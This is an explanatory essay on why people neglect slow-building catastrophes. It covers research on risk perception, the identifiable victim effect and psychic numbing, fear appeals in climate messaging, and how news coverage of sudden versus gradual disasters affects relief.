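Most people haven't experienced a catastrophe, and Weber argued in a 2006 paper that this is one reason global warming doesn't scare them. She drew on experiments comparing people who read the odds with people who learn them from experience.

In a 2004 study, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Others learned about the options by drawing cards from two unlabelled decks as often as they liked, and only 28% of them took the certain loss.

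The simplest explanation is that many people in the second group never saw the bad card. They typically drew about seven times from each deck, and a card with a 10% chance of appearing on each draw has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of not appearing in seven draws. Similarly, most people in flood-prone places go years without seeing a flood. Weber also argued that people give recent experience extra weight, so a family flooded last spring may overreact for a while.

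This helps explain why people can seem to both neglect and exaggerate rare dangers. They tend to give too little weight to dangers they know only from uneventful experience and too much to those they have read about in vivid detail or just lived through. The difference between reading about risks and sampling them is well established in experiments, though it is smaller on average than in this example. It is less clear that this difference applies to climate change, because people learn about the climate from experience and description at once.

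### The roads after 11 September

Most of this evidence concerns opinions and small hypothetical choices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers could look for the effect of dread on behaviour, because many Americans temporarily stopped flying and driving the same distance is far more dangerous.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes after the September 11 attacks with the average for the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001. In 2006 he estimated about 1,500 over a full year, several times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Traffic had grown most on rural interstates, the roads people use for long journeys.

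Gerd Gigerenzer argued that road deaths rose after the September 11 attacks because Americans afraid of flying drove instead. Jenny Su and colleagues objected in 2009 that Americans had not driven more than the existing trend would predict. They found the extra deaths concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and they blamed stress. Gigerenzer's account also fits poorly with Spain, where people took fewer trains after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in road deaths.

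In 2012, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared changes in traffic deaths across American states after the September 11 attacks. Deaths rose most where driving rose most, and driving rose most where there were more highways and cars per person. Distance from New York mattered less. This supports the idea that people switched to cars when they could, and it might explain why traffic deaths did not rise in Spain after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, since people there depended less on driving.

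It is reasonable to conclude that dread changed how Americans travelled after the September 11 attacks, and some probably died as a result. The estimate of 1,500 extra road deaths is less certain because it depends on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. New security queues also made flying slower, so some people may have driven to save time rather than out of fear.

### Intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous

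In a 2006 newspaper essay, Gilbert listed four features that make a threat alarming. He argued that human brains evolved among enemies and predators, so they are very good at spotting hostile people and objects flying towards them, but poor at reacting to a gas that accumulates over decades. In his view, global warming lacks all four features because nobody intends it, it offends few people's sense of decency, its worst effects lie in the future, and it proceeds too slowly for people to notice.

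Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people react more strongly to risks that seem immoral. In *The perceiver's social role and a risk's causal structure*, participants assigned more blame and felt more outrage when an environmental risk was caused by humans rather than nature. Their judgments of the consequences changed much less. Human causes may therefore make people angrier without making them think the damage is worse.

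Nuclear power, like earthquakes, alarms people even though nobody intends the harm.

The idea that people evolved to fear sudden mass death is speculative, because no experiment can recreate the conditions in which human brains evolved. The closest thing to a test is a set of simulations in which Nicolai Bodemer and colleagues (2013) compared populations that lost the same number of people either all at once or gradually. The sudden loss left the population smaller over time, especially when it killed children and young adults who had not yet had the chance to have children. Fear of sudden mass death could therefore have been useful to small groups, but the simulations can't show that evolution produced it. People could also learn it from their parents or from the news.

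### How distant does climate change feel?

Psychological distance is how remote a threat seems in time, place, social relationship or likelihood. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about distant things abstractly and near things in concrete detail. Many campaigners concluded that climate change fails to worry people because it seems to threaten strangers in the far future, and that local examples would fix this.

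Anne van Valkengoed, Goda Perlaviciute and Linda Steg challenged that lesson in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023). In polls from 121 countries, more than half of people thought climate change was happening now or would happen soon, and would affect where they lived. The researchers also found mixed evidence on whether people who feel closer to climate change do more about it, and experiments that made it feel closer had often failed to increase action.

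Distance may affect which action people favour. In *Hand in Hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) surveyed about 600 people in Britain and 309 in Switzerland. People who saw high risks near home were more willing to act personally, while those who saw serious risks far away were more likely to support public policies. This makes some sense, since a farmer who fears a local drought can change how he irrigates, but someone worried about other continents needs governments to act. However, the surveys used volunteers and measured everything at one time, so they can't show that making the danger seem closer would change anyone's mind.

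### Whose danger is it?

According to cultural cognition theory, a rival to all explanations based on a hazard's features, people judge dangers in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. Someone who prizes individual freedom and respects hierarchy has reason to play down a danger that calls for regulating industry, while someone who distrusts big business has reason to play it up.

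Mumpower and colleagues describe a 2011 study by the law professor Dan Kahan and others, in which people with hierarchical and individualistic values disagreed with people with egalitarian and communitarian values about what most experts believe on climate change, nuclear waste and gun regulation. Kahan's group also found that scientific literacy doesn't bring the two sides together, and that the people who are best with numbers are the most divided on climate change. If fear came mainly from failing to understand the science, the people best with numbers should have agreed most.

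Their own survey seems to show the opposite. Five ratings, including dread, the number of people affected and the likelihood of harm, predicted 79% of the variation in perceived climate risk, while age, sex, party, environmental values and similar traits predicted 25%. When the researchers put everything into one model, none of the personal traits significantly improved the prediction.

There are two problems with concluding from this that a hazard's features matter more than people's politics. First, asking how dreadful a threat is comes close to asking how risky it is, so dread may predict perceived risk strongly in part because both questions measure the same opinion. The study by You and Ju left out dread for that reason. Second, politics may affect perceived risk through dread. If Democrats find climate change more dreadful than Republicans do, and dread raises perceived risk, then party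 will seem irrelevant once a model includes dread, even if party caused the difference in dread.

*Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* reports from French data that people's values shaped how common, dreadful, beneficial or costly they considered a hazard, and that these impressions shaped how risky they thought it was. The hazards included nuclear power, global warming and the coronavirus. Values therefore probably matter most for hazards that are already political. They seem less able to explain why people on both political sides fear plane crashes more than falls at home.

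### The same threat, sudden or gradual

The cleanest test of the effect of speed would describe one danger to two groups, with the same death toll, as happening either in a day or over thirty years. *We care, but delegate* (Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper, reports two experiments in Italy that come fairly close. Some participants watched a short video about climate change causing natural disasters in Italy, others watched one about climate change gradually driving migrants there, and a control group watched one about the Earth's motion.

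In the first experiment, with 693 adults, the disaster video raised concern about the environment by a little under 0.4 standard deviations, about as much as the lake graphs in Liu's study raised ratings of climate impact. The migration video did not. People who saw the disaster video also gave more of a hypothetical sum to an environmental project. In the second experiment, 451 students decided how much real money to give to Greenpeace, and the disaster video raised donations by 0.24 standard deviations.

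Neither video increased what people contributed in a collective-risk game, in which a group must reach a target or risk losing what its members kept. After the disaster video, students facing a 90% risk of loss said more strongly that people ought to contribute, but they contributed no more themselves. The researchers think the students feared that others would not contribute their share. They also point to a shift in stress hormones after the disaster video, but it was only 0.02 standard deviations, too small to be strong evidence.

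The experiments are weaker evidence about speed than they appear, because the two videos differed in topic as well as pace. Italians may have strong views about migration unrelated to how fast it happens. Both climate videos also opened with footage of a 2022 glacier collapse in the Dolomites, so the "gradual" group saw a sudden disaster too. The "sudden" video, meanwhile, discussed desertification, which takes decades.

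## Does vivid imagery move people to act?

Charity posters usually show one child rather than a chart of child deaths, on the theory that a picture or a single story moves people to act when statistics don't. If that is right, slow-building catastrophes are at a disadvantage because they produce large numbers but few scenes worth photographing, and campaigners could overcome much of the public's neglect of them with better pictures.

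In a famous 1987 case, an 18-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the claim that people give more to help one named or pictured person than to help statistical victims. The best-known test of this claim is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006).

An experimenter approached 121 people at a Pennsylvania university and paid each five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person also got a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Others had a photograph and a few lines about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. People who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and those who read about Rokia gave $2.83.

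Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. These participants gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made giving more consistent, but only by reducing donations to Rokia.

Two further experiments produced the same lopsided pattern. In one, 159 people gave an average of $2.38 when shown Rokia's story alone, $1.14 when shown only statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 when shown both. Adding the statistics to her story cut donations by 40%. In the other, 165 people first either did arithmetic or described their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who did arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19 and those who described their feelings gave her $2.34, while the statistics drew about $1.50 from both groups.

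Small and colleagues conclude that calculation can suppress sympathy but can't create it. Their evidence that sympathy caused the difference in donations is weaker than their evidence that donations differed. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia didn't report clearly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, though their feelings predicted their donations better than the other group's did. Each version of the letter also went to only about thirty people, and large effects found in small experiments often turn out to be exaggerated.

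Sympathy may depend on how quickly a catastrophe unfolds as well as on how many victims it has. Small (2010) observes that chronic destitution seems to move people less than sudden devastation. One possible reason is that people respond to loss, so a family that has just lost its home gets more sympathy than a family that never had one, even if both need the same help.

### Two curves of concern

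Psychic numbing means that people feel less as the number of victims grows. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term in 1967 for the way rescue workers at Hiroshima shut off their feelings to keep working. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) uses it to explain why governments and the public have repeatedly ignored genocide.

On the first of Slovic's curves, concern rises more and more slowly as deaths increase, instead of in the straight line it would follow if every life counted equally. Perceived brightness follows a similar curve. In some studies it grows roughly with the square root of a light's intensity, so a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright. If concern followed the same rule, 100 deaths would feel ten times as bad as one, and 10,000 would feel a hundred times as bad.

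The square root is only an illustration of how such a curve would affect concern about slow-building harm. The 241 deaths on board Air India Flight 171, felt as a separate event, would produce about 15.5 units of concern. Adding 241 deaths to the 4.9 million that outdoor fine particles cause in a year would raise concern by about 0.05 units, almost 300 times less, because so many people had already died.

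The evidence for this curve comes mostly from questions about hypothetical spending. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The typical answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. In another study, students supported an airport safety measure more strongly when it would save 98% of 150 lives than when it would save 150 lives.

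These answers suggest that people judge the proportion of victims saved more readily than the number. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, similarly concluded from ten studies with 9,187 people that when people see one project at a time, the proportion it would rescue is the easiest feature to evaluate. Almost any affordable measure against a problem as large as global air pollution saves a tiny proportion of its victims.

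On Slovic's second curve, concern is highest for one victim, starts to fall at two, and eventually collapses. Researchers call this decline in willingness to help "compassion fade." Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israelis to contribute to treatment costing 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, for either one sick child or a group of eight, and people gave more for the one child. In Sweden, students offered less to Rokia and a boy named Moussa together than other students offered to either child alone.

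On the first curve, concern rises slowly as the death toll grows, but on the second it falls. The evidence for the second curve is weaker, and even Kogut and Ritov's participants did not always favour the single child. When they had to choose between helping one child and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. People seem to overlook numbers when they see only one appeal, but to use them sensibly when they can compare appeals.

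Compassion fade may also depend on how much people already care. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013), 181 American students read about a plan to build 450 breeding platforms for wood storks after a hurricane. Students who did not call themselves environmentalists would have given $14.46 when the population was 1,100 birds but $9.49 when it was 25,000. Environmentalists would have given about the same in both cases. In a second experiment, non-environmentalists offered more for one named polar bear than for the whole species, while environmentalists offered about the same for both.

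Markowitz and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which information about all polar bears produced stronger support for environmental policies than information about one bear. Focusing on a single victim may therefore help raise donations but be less effective at winning support for laws, perhaps because people don't see one animal in trouble as a reason to pass a law.

### Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 a Syrian toddler, Alan Kurdi, drowned while his family was trying to cross from Turkey to Greece. Photographs of his body on a Turkish beach reached more than 20 million people on social media, and newspapers around the world put them on their front pages. By then the war in Syria had killed about 250,000 people, and monitoring groups had regularly published the rising toll.

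The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month before the photograph appeared, so its records cover donations before and after it. People gave an average of 34,284 kronor a day in the week before and 1.9 million a day in the week after. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* also cites this 55-fold increase. The daily average fell to about 405,000 kronor in the second week and 58,000 by the sixth, which researchers could not distinguish from the original level. The number of people seeking asylum in Sweden stayed high throughout, so a drop in need does not explain why donations fell.

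Some of the response lasted longer. The number of people signing up to give monthly rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none of them had cancelled by January. Monthly donors decide once, and their payments then continue whether or not the photograph still moves them.

Canada, where Alan's family had hoped to settle, was in the middle of an election campaign. The photograph made refugees a major issue, according to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*, and Canada resettled some 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. The same article cites a survey in which 83% of Canadians who had privately sponsored refugees said Alan's death had influenced them "very" or "somewhat". The survey covered only sponsors, so it can't show what proportion of Canadians the photograph moved to act, but it is good evidence that the photograph moved some of them to do something costly.

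Online concern also lasted for a while. *When neoliberals become activists* cites research linking tweets about Alan's death with expressions of solidarity ten weeks later, though people who tweeted about him may have cared more about refugees to begin with.

Later deaths drew far less reaction. The drowning of about 700 refugees in May 2016 received much less news coverage and little response from politicians. Lemeshko's *Psychic Numbing and Climate Change* reports a similar decline in Australia, where donations and activism surged during the 2019–20 bushfires and fell sharply within months.

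### Weak effects in larger studies

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people much more than abstract information does. Two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for this. Messages with pictures, video or colourful language were mostly no more persuasive than dull versions of the same messages. Individual case histories did tend to outweigh statistics, but Taylor and Thompson suspected that people make poor use of statistics whether or not the alternative is vivid.

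Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, also found that vividness often has no effect on attitudes and can either help or hurt a message. They argue that the effect depends on what the message brings to mind. A vivid advertisement for a seaside holiday makes people think harder about the seaside, including sunburn and traffic. By the same logic, a frightening film about climate change could make some viewers think of flooded cities and others of campaigners they dislike.

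The identifiable victim effect has also proved smaller under closer study. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments found an average correlation of only 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen an identified victim would be more generous than a randomly chosen person who had not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was reliable mainly for a photographed child in poverty who was not to blame, an image similar to those charities already use.

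Even that average may be too high. In the largest study in the meta-analysis, with 12,802 people, the correlation was 0.004. Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data, found signs that journals had published successful experiments more readily than failures, and estimated the true correlation at 0.002.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia study. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the attempt as a failed replication in *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in its online atlas of such studies. The type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the first of the original experiments, but for none in the replication, where the margin of error extended only to 0.3%.

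Another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight, this time with 1,835 Americans who imagined giving away part of a $5 payment. Neither the number of children nor the names and photographs changed how much people were willing to give or how upset or responsible they felt.

The evidence on compassion fade is more mixed. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) reports a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, in which people were less willing to help larger groups and also gave them less help. If journals favoured positive results here too, the true effect is probably smaller than the published studies suggest. People helped large groups less because they expected less satisfaction from giving and thought their help would make less difference. Differences in empathy did not explain the effect.

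People may give less when there are more victims because they doubt their money will help, which would undercut the usual account of numbing, in which people stop giving because they stop feeling. A donor can imagine $5 buying a meal for one child but may reasonably wonder what it will buy for three million.

Sympathy also seems hard to produce deliberately. In *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025), participants did a short exercise and then read testimonies, in one study from Syrian refugees. The exercises could lower empathy but not raise it. This matches the one-sided pattern that Small and colleagues found, though their main result has not held up.

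### Why one photograph can still cause a surge

Donations rose 55-fold after the photograph, but in large experiments a photograph makes almost no difference. Both results can be true because a famous photograph mainly gets people to look, and the experiments leave that effect out. Everyone in an experiment reads the appeal, whether it contains a child's face or a table of figures, but outside the laboratory most people never see the table. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness matters mainly when messages compete for attention.

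Suppose one in a hundred people who read about Syrian refugees donates. If a photograph raises the number of readers from 10,000 to a million, donations will rise from 100 to 10,000 even though no reader has become more generous.

The Swedish records fit this explanation fairly well. The number of daily donations rose more than 100-fold while the amount donated rose 55-fold, so the average gift fell by almost half. The photograph brought in many small donors. It may also have made readers more likely to give, but this is impossible to tell from the records, which don't include people who read about refugees and gave nothing.

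Another reason for the gap is that people choose their examples after they know which images had an effect. Photographers took many pictures of refugees in danger before and after September 2015, and hardly anyone remembers them. Using the photograph of Alan Kurdi as the example therefore exaggerates the effect of a typical one. His photograph also appeared when Europe was already arguing about refugees, and a reader who wanted to help could find an open fund within minutes.

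Campaigners can't count on a picture to cause a surge of attention, and any surge will probably last weeks, while droughts and air pollution need attention for decades. Editors also decide which pictures most people see, and they rarely have a reason to run the same picture of slow harm twice.

### Disaster films

A film holds an audience for two hours, so it should be a stronger test of vivid imagery than a photograph. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Supporters of the nuclear arms race feared it would turn the public against them, and their opponents hoped it would.

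William Adams and colleagues polled Americans across the country before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions on nuclear policy. Most viewers presumably already thought nuclear war was horrifying. The film showed them the horror in detail, but it didn't settle what Americans disagreed about, which was whether more missiles or fewer would prevent a nuclear war.

The film may have mattered more to President Ronald Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He later signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, although historians disagree about how much the film contributed to the treaty.

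*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed climate change, a slow-building catastrophe, freezing the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that people who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, even after he adjusted for their politics and other characteristics. They also said they were more willing to act. But people who were already worried may have been more eager to see the film. Only about a tenth of adults saw it, so it could not have moved national opinion far.

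Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British viewers before and after they watched the film. Viewers became more anxious about climate change, and many said they wanted to do something about it. But they had trouble separating the science from the fiction, and became less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. They also lacked information about what they could do. Viewers who dismiss a film's implausibly sudden ice age may also dismiss part of the real danger.

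Lewandowsky and Whitmarsh (2018), in *Climate communication for biologists*, suggest using pictures that are emotional and accurate, such as photographs of the same glacier taken decades apart. A polar bear may be starving for reasons other than climate change, but nearly all the world's glaciers are shrinking, so one glacier fairly represents the trend. Like the graphs of frozen lakes, paired photographs also show many small changes at once.

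### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The studies of films measured worry and good intentions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared these measures with effort. They chose eleven messages and tasks from behavioural scientists' best ideas and tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one of the eleven or, as a control, read a passage of literature. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to produce negative emotions.

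| Outcome | Measure | Most effective of the eleven | Change compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Agreement that climate change is real and serious | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3% |
| Policy support | Agreement with nine policies, such as carbon taxes | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6% |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about diet and emissions on social media | Negative emotions | +12.1% |
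| Effort | Pages of a dull number-checking task, each of which paid for a real tree | None | No gain; several reduced planting |

Of the eleven interventions tested, the message designed to provoke negative emotions had by far the largest effect, but that effect was on social media sharing, the easiest action. People who saw the message planted fewer trees than those who read a passage of literature instead. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who started out sceptical or unsure.

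Tree planting may have dropped because people who had already spent time on a long message wanted to finish the survey. The messages that reduced planting took the longest to read or complete. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the eleven messages increased planting, but the negative-emotion message did not. They also suggest that making the danger seem huge could make planting a tree seem pointless.

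People who were willing to share the fact also tended to plant more trees, whichever message they had received, so sharing wasn't just a substitute for effort. Willing sharers probably already cared more about the climate, and the frightening message led more people to share who weren't willing to do much else.

Making climate change feel closer had similarly mixed results. It raised belief slightly but appeared to reduce tree planting, which supports van Valkengoed and colleagues' doubts about campaigns that try to reduce psychological distance.

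The tournament has limits as a guide to public action. Half of all participants planted the maximum of eight trees, which left little room for improvement. Checking numbers on a screen is also very different from voting or joining a campaign. Still, experts had chosen these ideas because they thought they would work. In a linked study, academics asked to forecast the American results predicted behaviour no better than simply assuming that nothing would have any effect.

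### Fear and something to do

Health campaigners have tested frightening messages for much longer than climate campaigners. In 1965 the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some with more frightening descriptions and pictures than others. Some students also got a practical plan, which included a campus map showing the health centre and suggested they work out when they could go. About 28% of the students with a plan got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without one. Students who got the more frightening booklets said they were keener on vaccination, but were no more likely to get vaccinated.

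Students who got the plan without a frightening booklet did not go to get the vaccine either, so some fear seems to have been necessary. Beyond that, a map did more good than extra fear.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, explains why fear moves some people to act and not others. People first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they are capable of it, which Witte calls efficacy. People who answer yes to both act to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they can reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the threat is exaggerated or distrusting whoever raised it.

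The model fits the results of an experiment described in *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes*. American students watched either a gorier or a milder video about whaling, which either did or didn't show a Greenpeace crew saving whales. Both the gore and the successful rescue made students say they were more willing to help. Again, the experiment didn't measure whether they acted.

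The largest summary of research on frightening messages is a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. The messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they told people what to do and that it would help, when the danger was severe and likely, and when people had to act only once. They had some effect even without advice, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired.

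In an earlier analysis from 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. They found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Few experiments qualified, so the estimate is less precise, but it is the better guide to action because it leaves out attitudes and intentions.

Climate change is a harder case than tetanus because people can't remove their own risk by acting alone, as a frightened student can with one tetanus injection. Frightened people who are told to recycle may sensibly conclude that recycling won't protect them. Climate change is also politically divisive. This may be why the gloomy message in the 63-country study reduced policy support among doubters, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of backfiring in their mostly health-related studies.

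If that is the obstacle, messages about what people can achieve together should work better than messages about individual habits. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes a 2025 tournament that tested 17 messages on more than 31,000 Americans. The message that best persuaded people to speak up in public or contact politicians stressed how much they could accomplish together and how good it feels to take part. It raised such advocacy by up to ten percentage points. Telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund have both promoted, did not change their behaviour.

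Even so, people can believe that a group could succeed without trusting its members to contribute. This may be why the disaster video in the Italian experiments raised donations to Greenpeace but not contributions in the collective-risk game.

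## Why do sudden disasters get more news, money and political credit?

A photograph can bring in donations only if an editor prints it, and editors have limited space. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The American ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, which released US relief money, but he made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims got no US government relief.

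*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the best-known study of whether news coverage affects who gets help, opens with the two storms. The economists Eisensee and Strömberg collected records of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American networks covered roughly a tenth of them in the evening news, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about a fifth.

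Disasters that appeared on television were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief. This is weak evidence that coverage leads to relief, because worse disasters attract more of both, and officials sometimes alert reporters to a disaster they already want to help with.

### Competing with the Olympics

To isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers needed something that changes how much airtime a disaster gets but not how much help it needs. The Olympic Games take up airtime, their dates are known years ahead, and they don't make an earthquake any worse. If disasters during the Games get less relief, lost airtime is the likely reason.

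They also used a broader measure, "news pressure", the number of minutes the evening news gives to its first three segments, and averaged it over the 40 days after each disaster. News pressure reached 16.5 minutes in half-hour broadcasts on the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and 6 points less likely to get relief, which cut its chance of relief by almost a third. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. A disaster in the busiest news period had to kill about six times as many people as one in the quietest to have the same chance.

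Neither measure was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected, as the method requires. The Games could also have distracted officials directly, but the result held when Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the politically troubled Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984.

Eisensee and Strömberg call the effect of news on relief decisions the only plausible explanation for the drop in relief during the Olympics. Television is probably not the only kind of news involved, though. Six relief decisions were lost for every five lost television stories, which would be impossible if the Olympics affected relief only through television. Both figures are imprecise, so the excess may be chance, but the Olympics may also have pushed disasters out of the newspapers. Marginal Revolution's *What determines foreign aid after a disaster?* (2005) describes a study by three political scientists in which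 each *New York Times* story about a disaster was associated with over half a million dollars more in American relief. That figure may be too high, because the study had nothing like the Olympics to separate the effect of a story from the effect of whatever made the disaster newsworthy.

For most disasters, news coverage makes little difference to whether relief is sent. The United States was certain to help after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and many small landslides will get no help even if they appear on television. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points on average. For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, they estimate an increase of about 70 points, but the margin of error runs from under 20 points to 100.

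### Forty thousand deaths for one

The type of disaster matters even more for coverage than the timing. This table shows some of the differences that Eisensee and Strömberg found.

| Disaster | Share on US network news | Share that got US relief | Deaths needed to match the coverage of one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
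| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

Writers often misquote the last ratio as 40,000 drought deaths for one volcano death. The mistake comes from the article itself. The blog post *Not surprising and yet* (2007) reproduces the published introduction, which applies the ratio to drought. *Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017) and Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) reproduce a later passage that correctly applies it to food shortage. The ratio for drought is about 2,400 to one.

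To get these ratios, the researchers estimated how much more likely the networks were to cover each type of disaster, after adjusting for the country, the date and the number of people killed and affected. The chance of coverage was 64 points higher for volcanoes than for food shortages, and each tenfold rise in deaths added about 14 points. A food shortage would therefore need about 4.6 tenfold rises in deaths, or about 40,000 times as many deaths (10 to the power of 4.6), to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano.

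The ratio depends exponentially on the gap, so a small error in the gap produces a large error in the ratio. If the true gap were 10 points smaller, the ratio would be about 7,500. The data include only 38 food shortages, and 3% of 38 is about one, so the study's best-known number depends on very few cases. The general order of the table is much more reliable than the exact ratios.

The researchers' count also probably misses some coverage of slow disasters, because it includes only stories that appeared between two days before and 40 days after the disaster's recorded start. A drought may not make the news until it has lasted a year.

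The relief column shows that, surprisingly, droughts received American help more often than earthquakes did, despite getting much less airtime. Aid officials evidently learn about slow disasters from sources other than the evening news. But droughts in the data killed far more people on average, so they may still have got less help than they needed. The researchers recorded only whether a disaster got relief, not whether the amount was adequate.

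### Disaster news around the world

A much larger recent study of online news found a pattern similar to the one on American television before 2002. Thiemo Fetzer and Prashant Garg used a European Commission database that tracks news sources in 190 countries to see which disasters since 2016 attracted coverage abroad. The version in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers more than 2,600 disasters, according to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026).

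In an earlier version, *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (2025), Fetzer and Garg measured the change in the number of articles foreign outlets published about a country in the three days after a disaster there. The number rose by 7.4% after earthquakes, 2.9% after industrial and transport accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. They found no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

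A three-day window can hardly capture a drought, which has no obvious first day. Floods are a better test of whether suddenness attracts coverage, because most start quickly on a clear date. Their low coverage suggests that suddenness alone is not enough. Floods are also very common, which may make each one seem less newsworthy.

Coverage also rose markedly once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. Personal ties between countries mattered too, which the researchers measured partly by counting Facebook friendships. They estimate that a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much attention in the German media as one that killed 43 in Italy. In the Indian media, a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh would get as much attention as one that killed 100 in Italy.

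Fetzer and Garg studied only foreign coverage. Local newspapers do report droughts, so the bias matters most when the people who could help live elsewhere. This is true of climate change, because the countries that emit most are often not those that suffer most. Fetzer thinks the bias makes the effects of warming easier to ignore until they happen at home.

A media campaign can sometimes make up for a lack of news coverage. *Death and the Media* (2024) cites case studies in which campaigns appear to have reduced smoking and HIV infections. Both are slow dangers, but in these cases someone planned and paid for the publicity.

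### The issue-attention cycle

A slow problem that gets into the news doesn't necessarily stay there. In his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.

At first, experts know about a serious problem but the public pays little attention. Then an event alarms people, and they become confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn how much a solution would cost, and that people who benefit from the way things are would have to make sacrifices. Many become discouraged or bored, and another issue draws the public's attention. After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies and programmes that politicians created at the peak usually survive.

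Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are unexciting. Many slow-building catastrophes fit that description. He expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than most concerns, because pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone.

After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, for example, the federal government began a large project to improve the city's flood defences, due to be finished in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The survey questions differed, and engineers had repaired some of the damage by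 then, but a fall that large probably reflects some loss of interest too.

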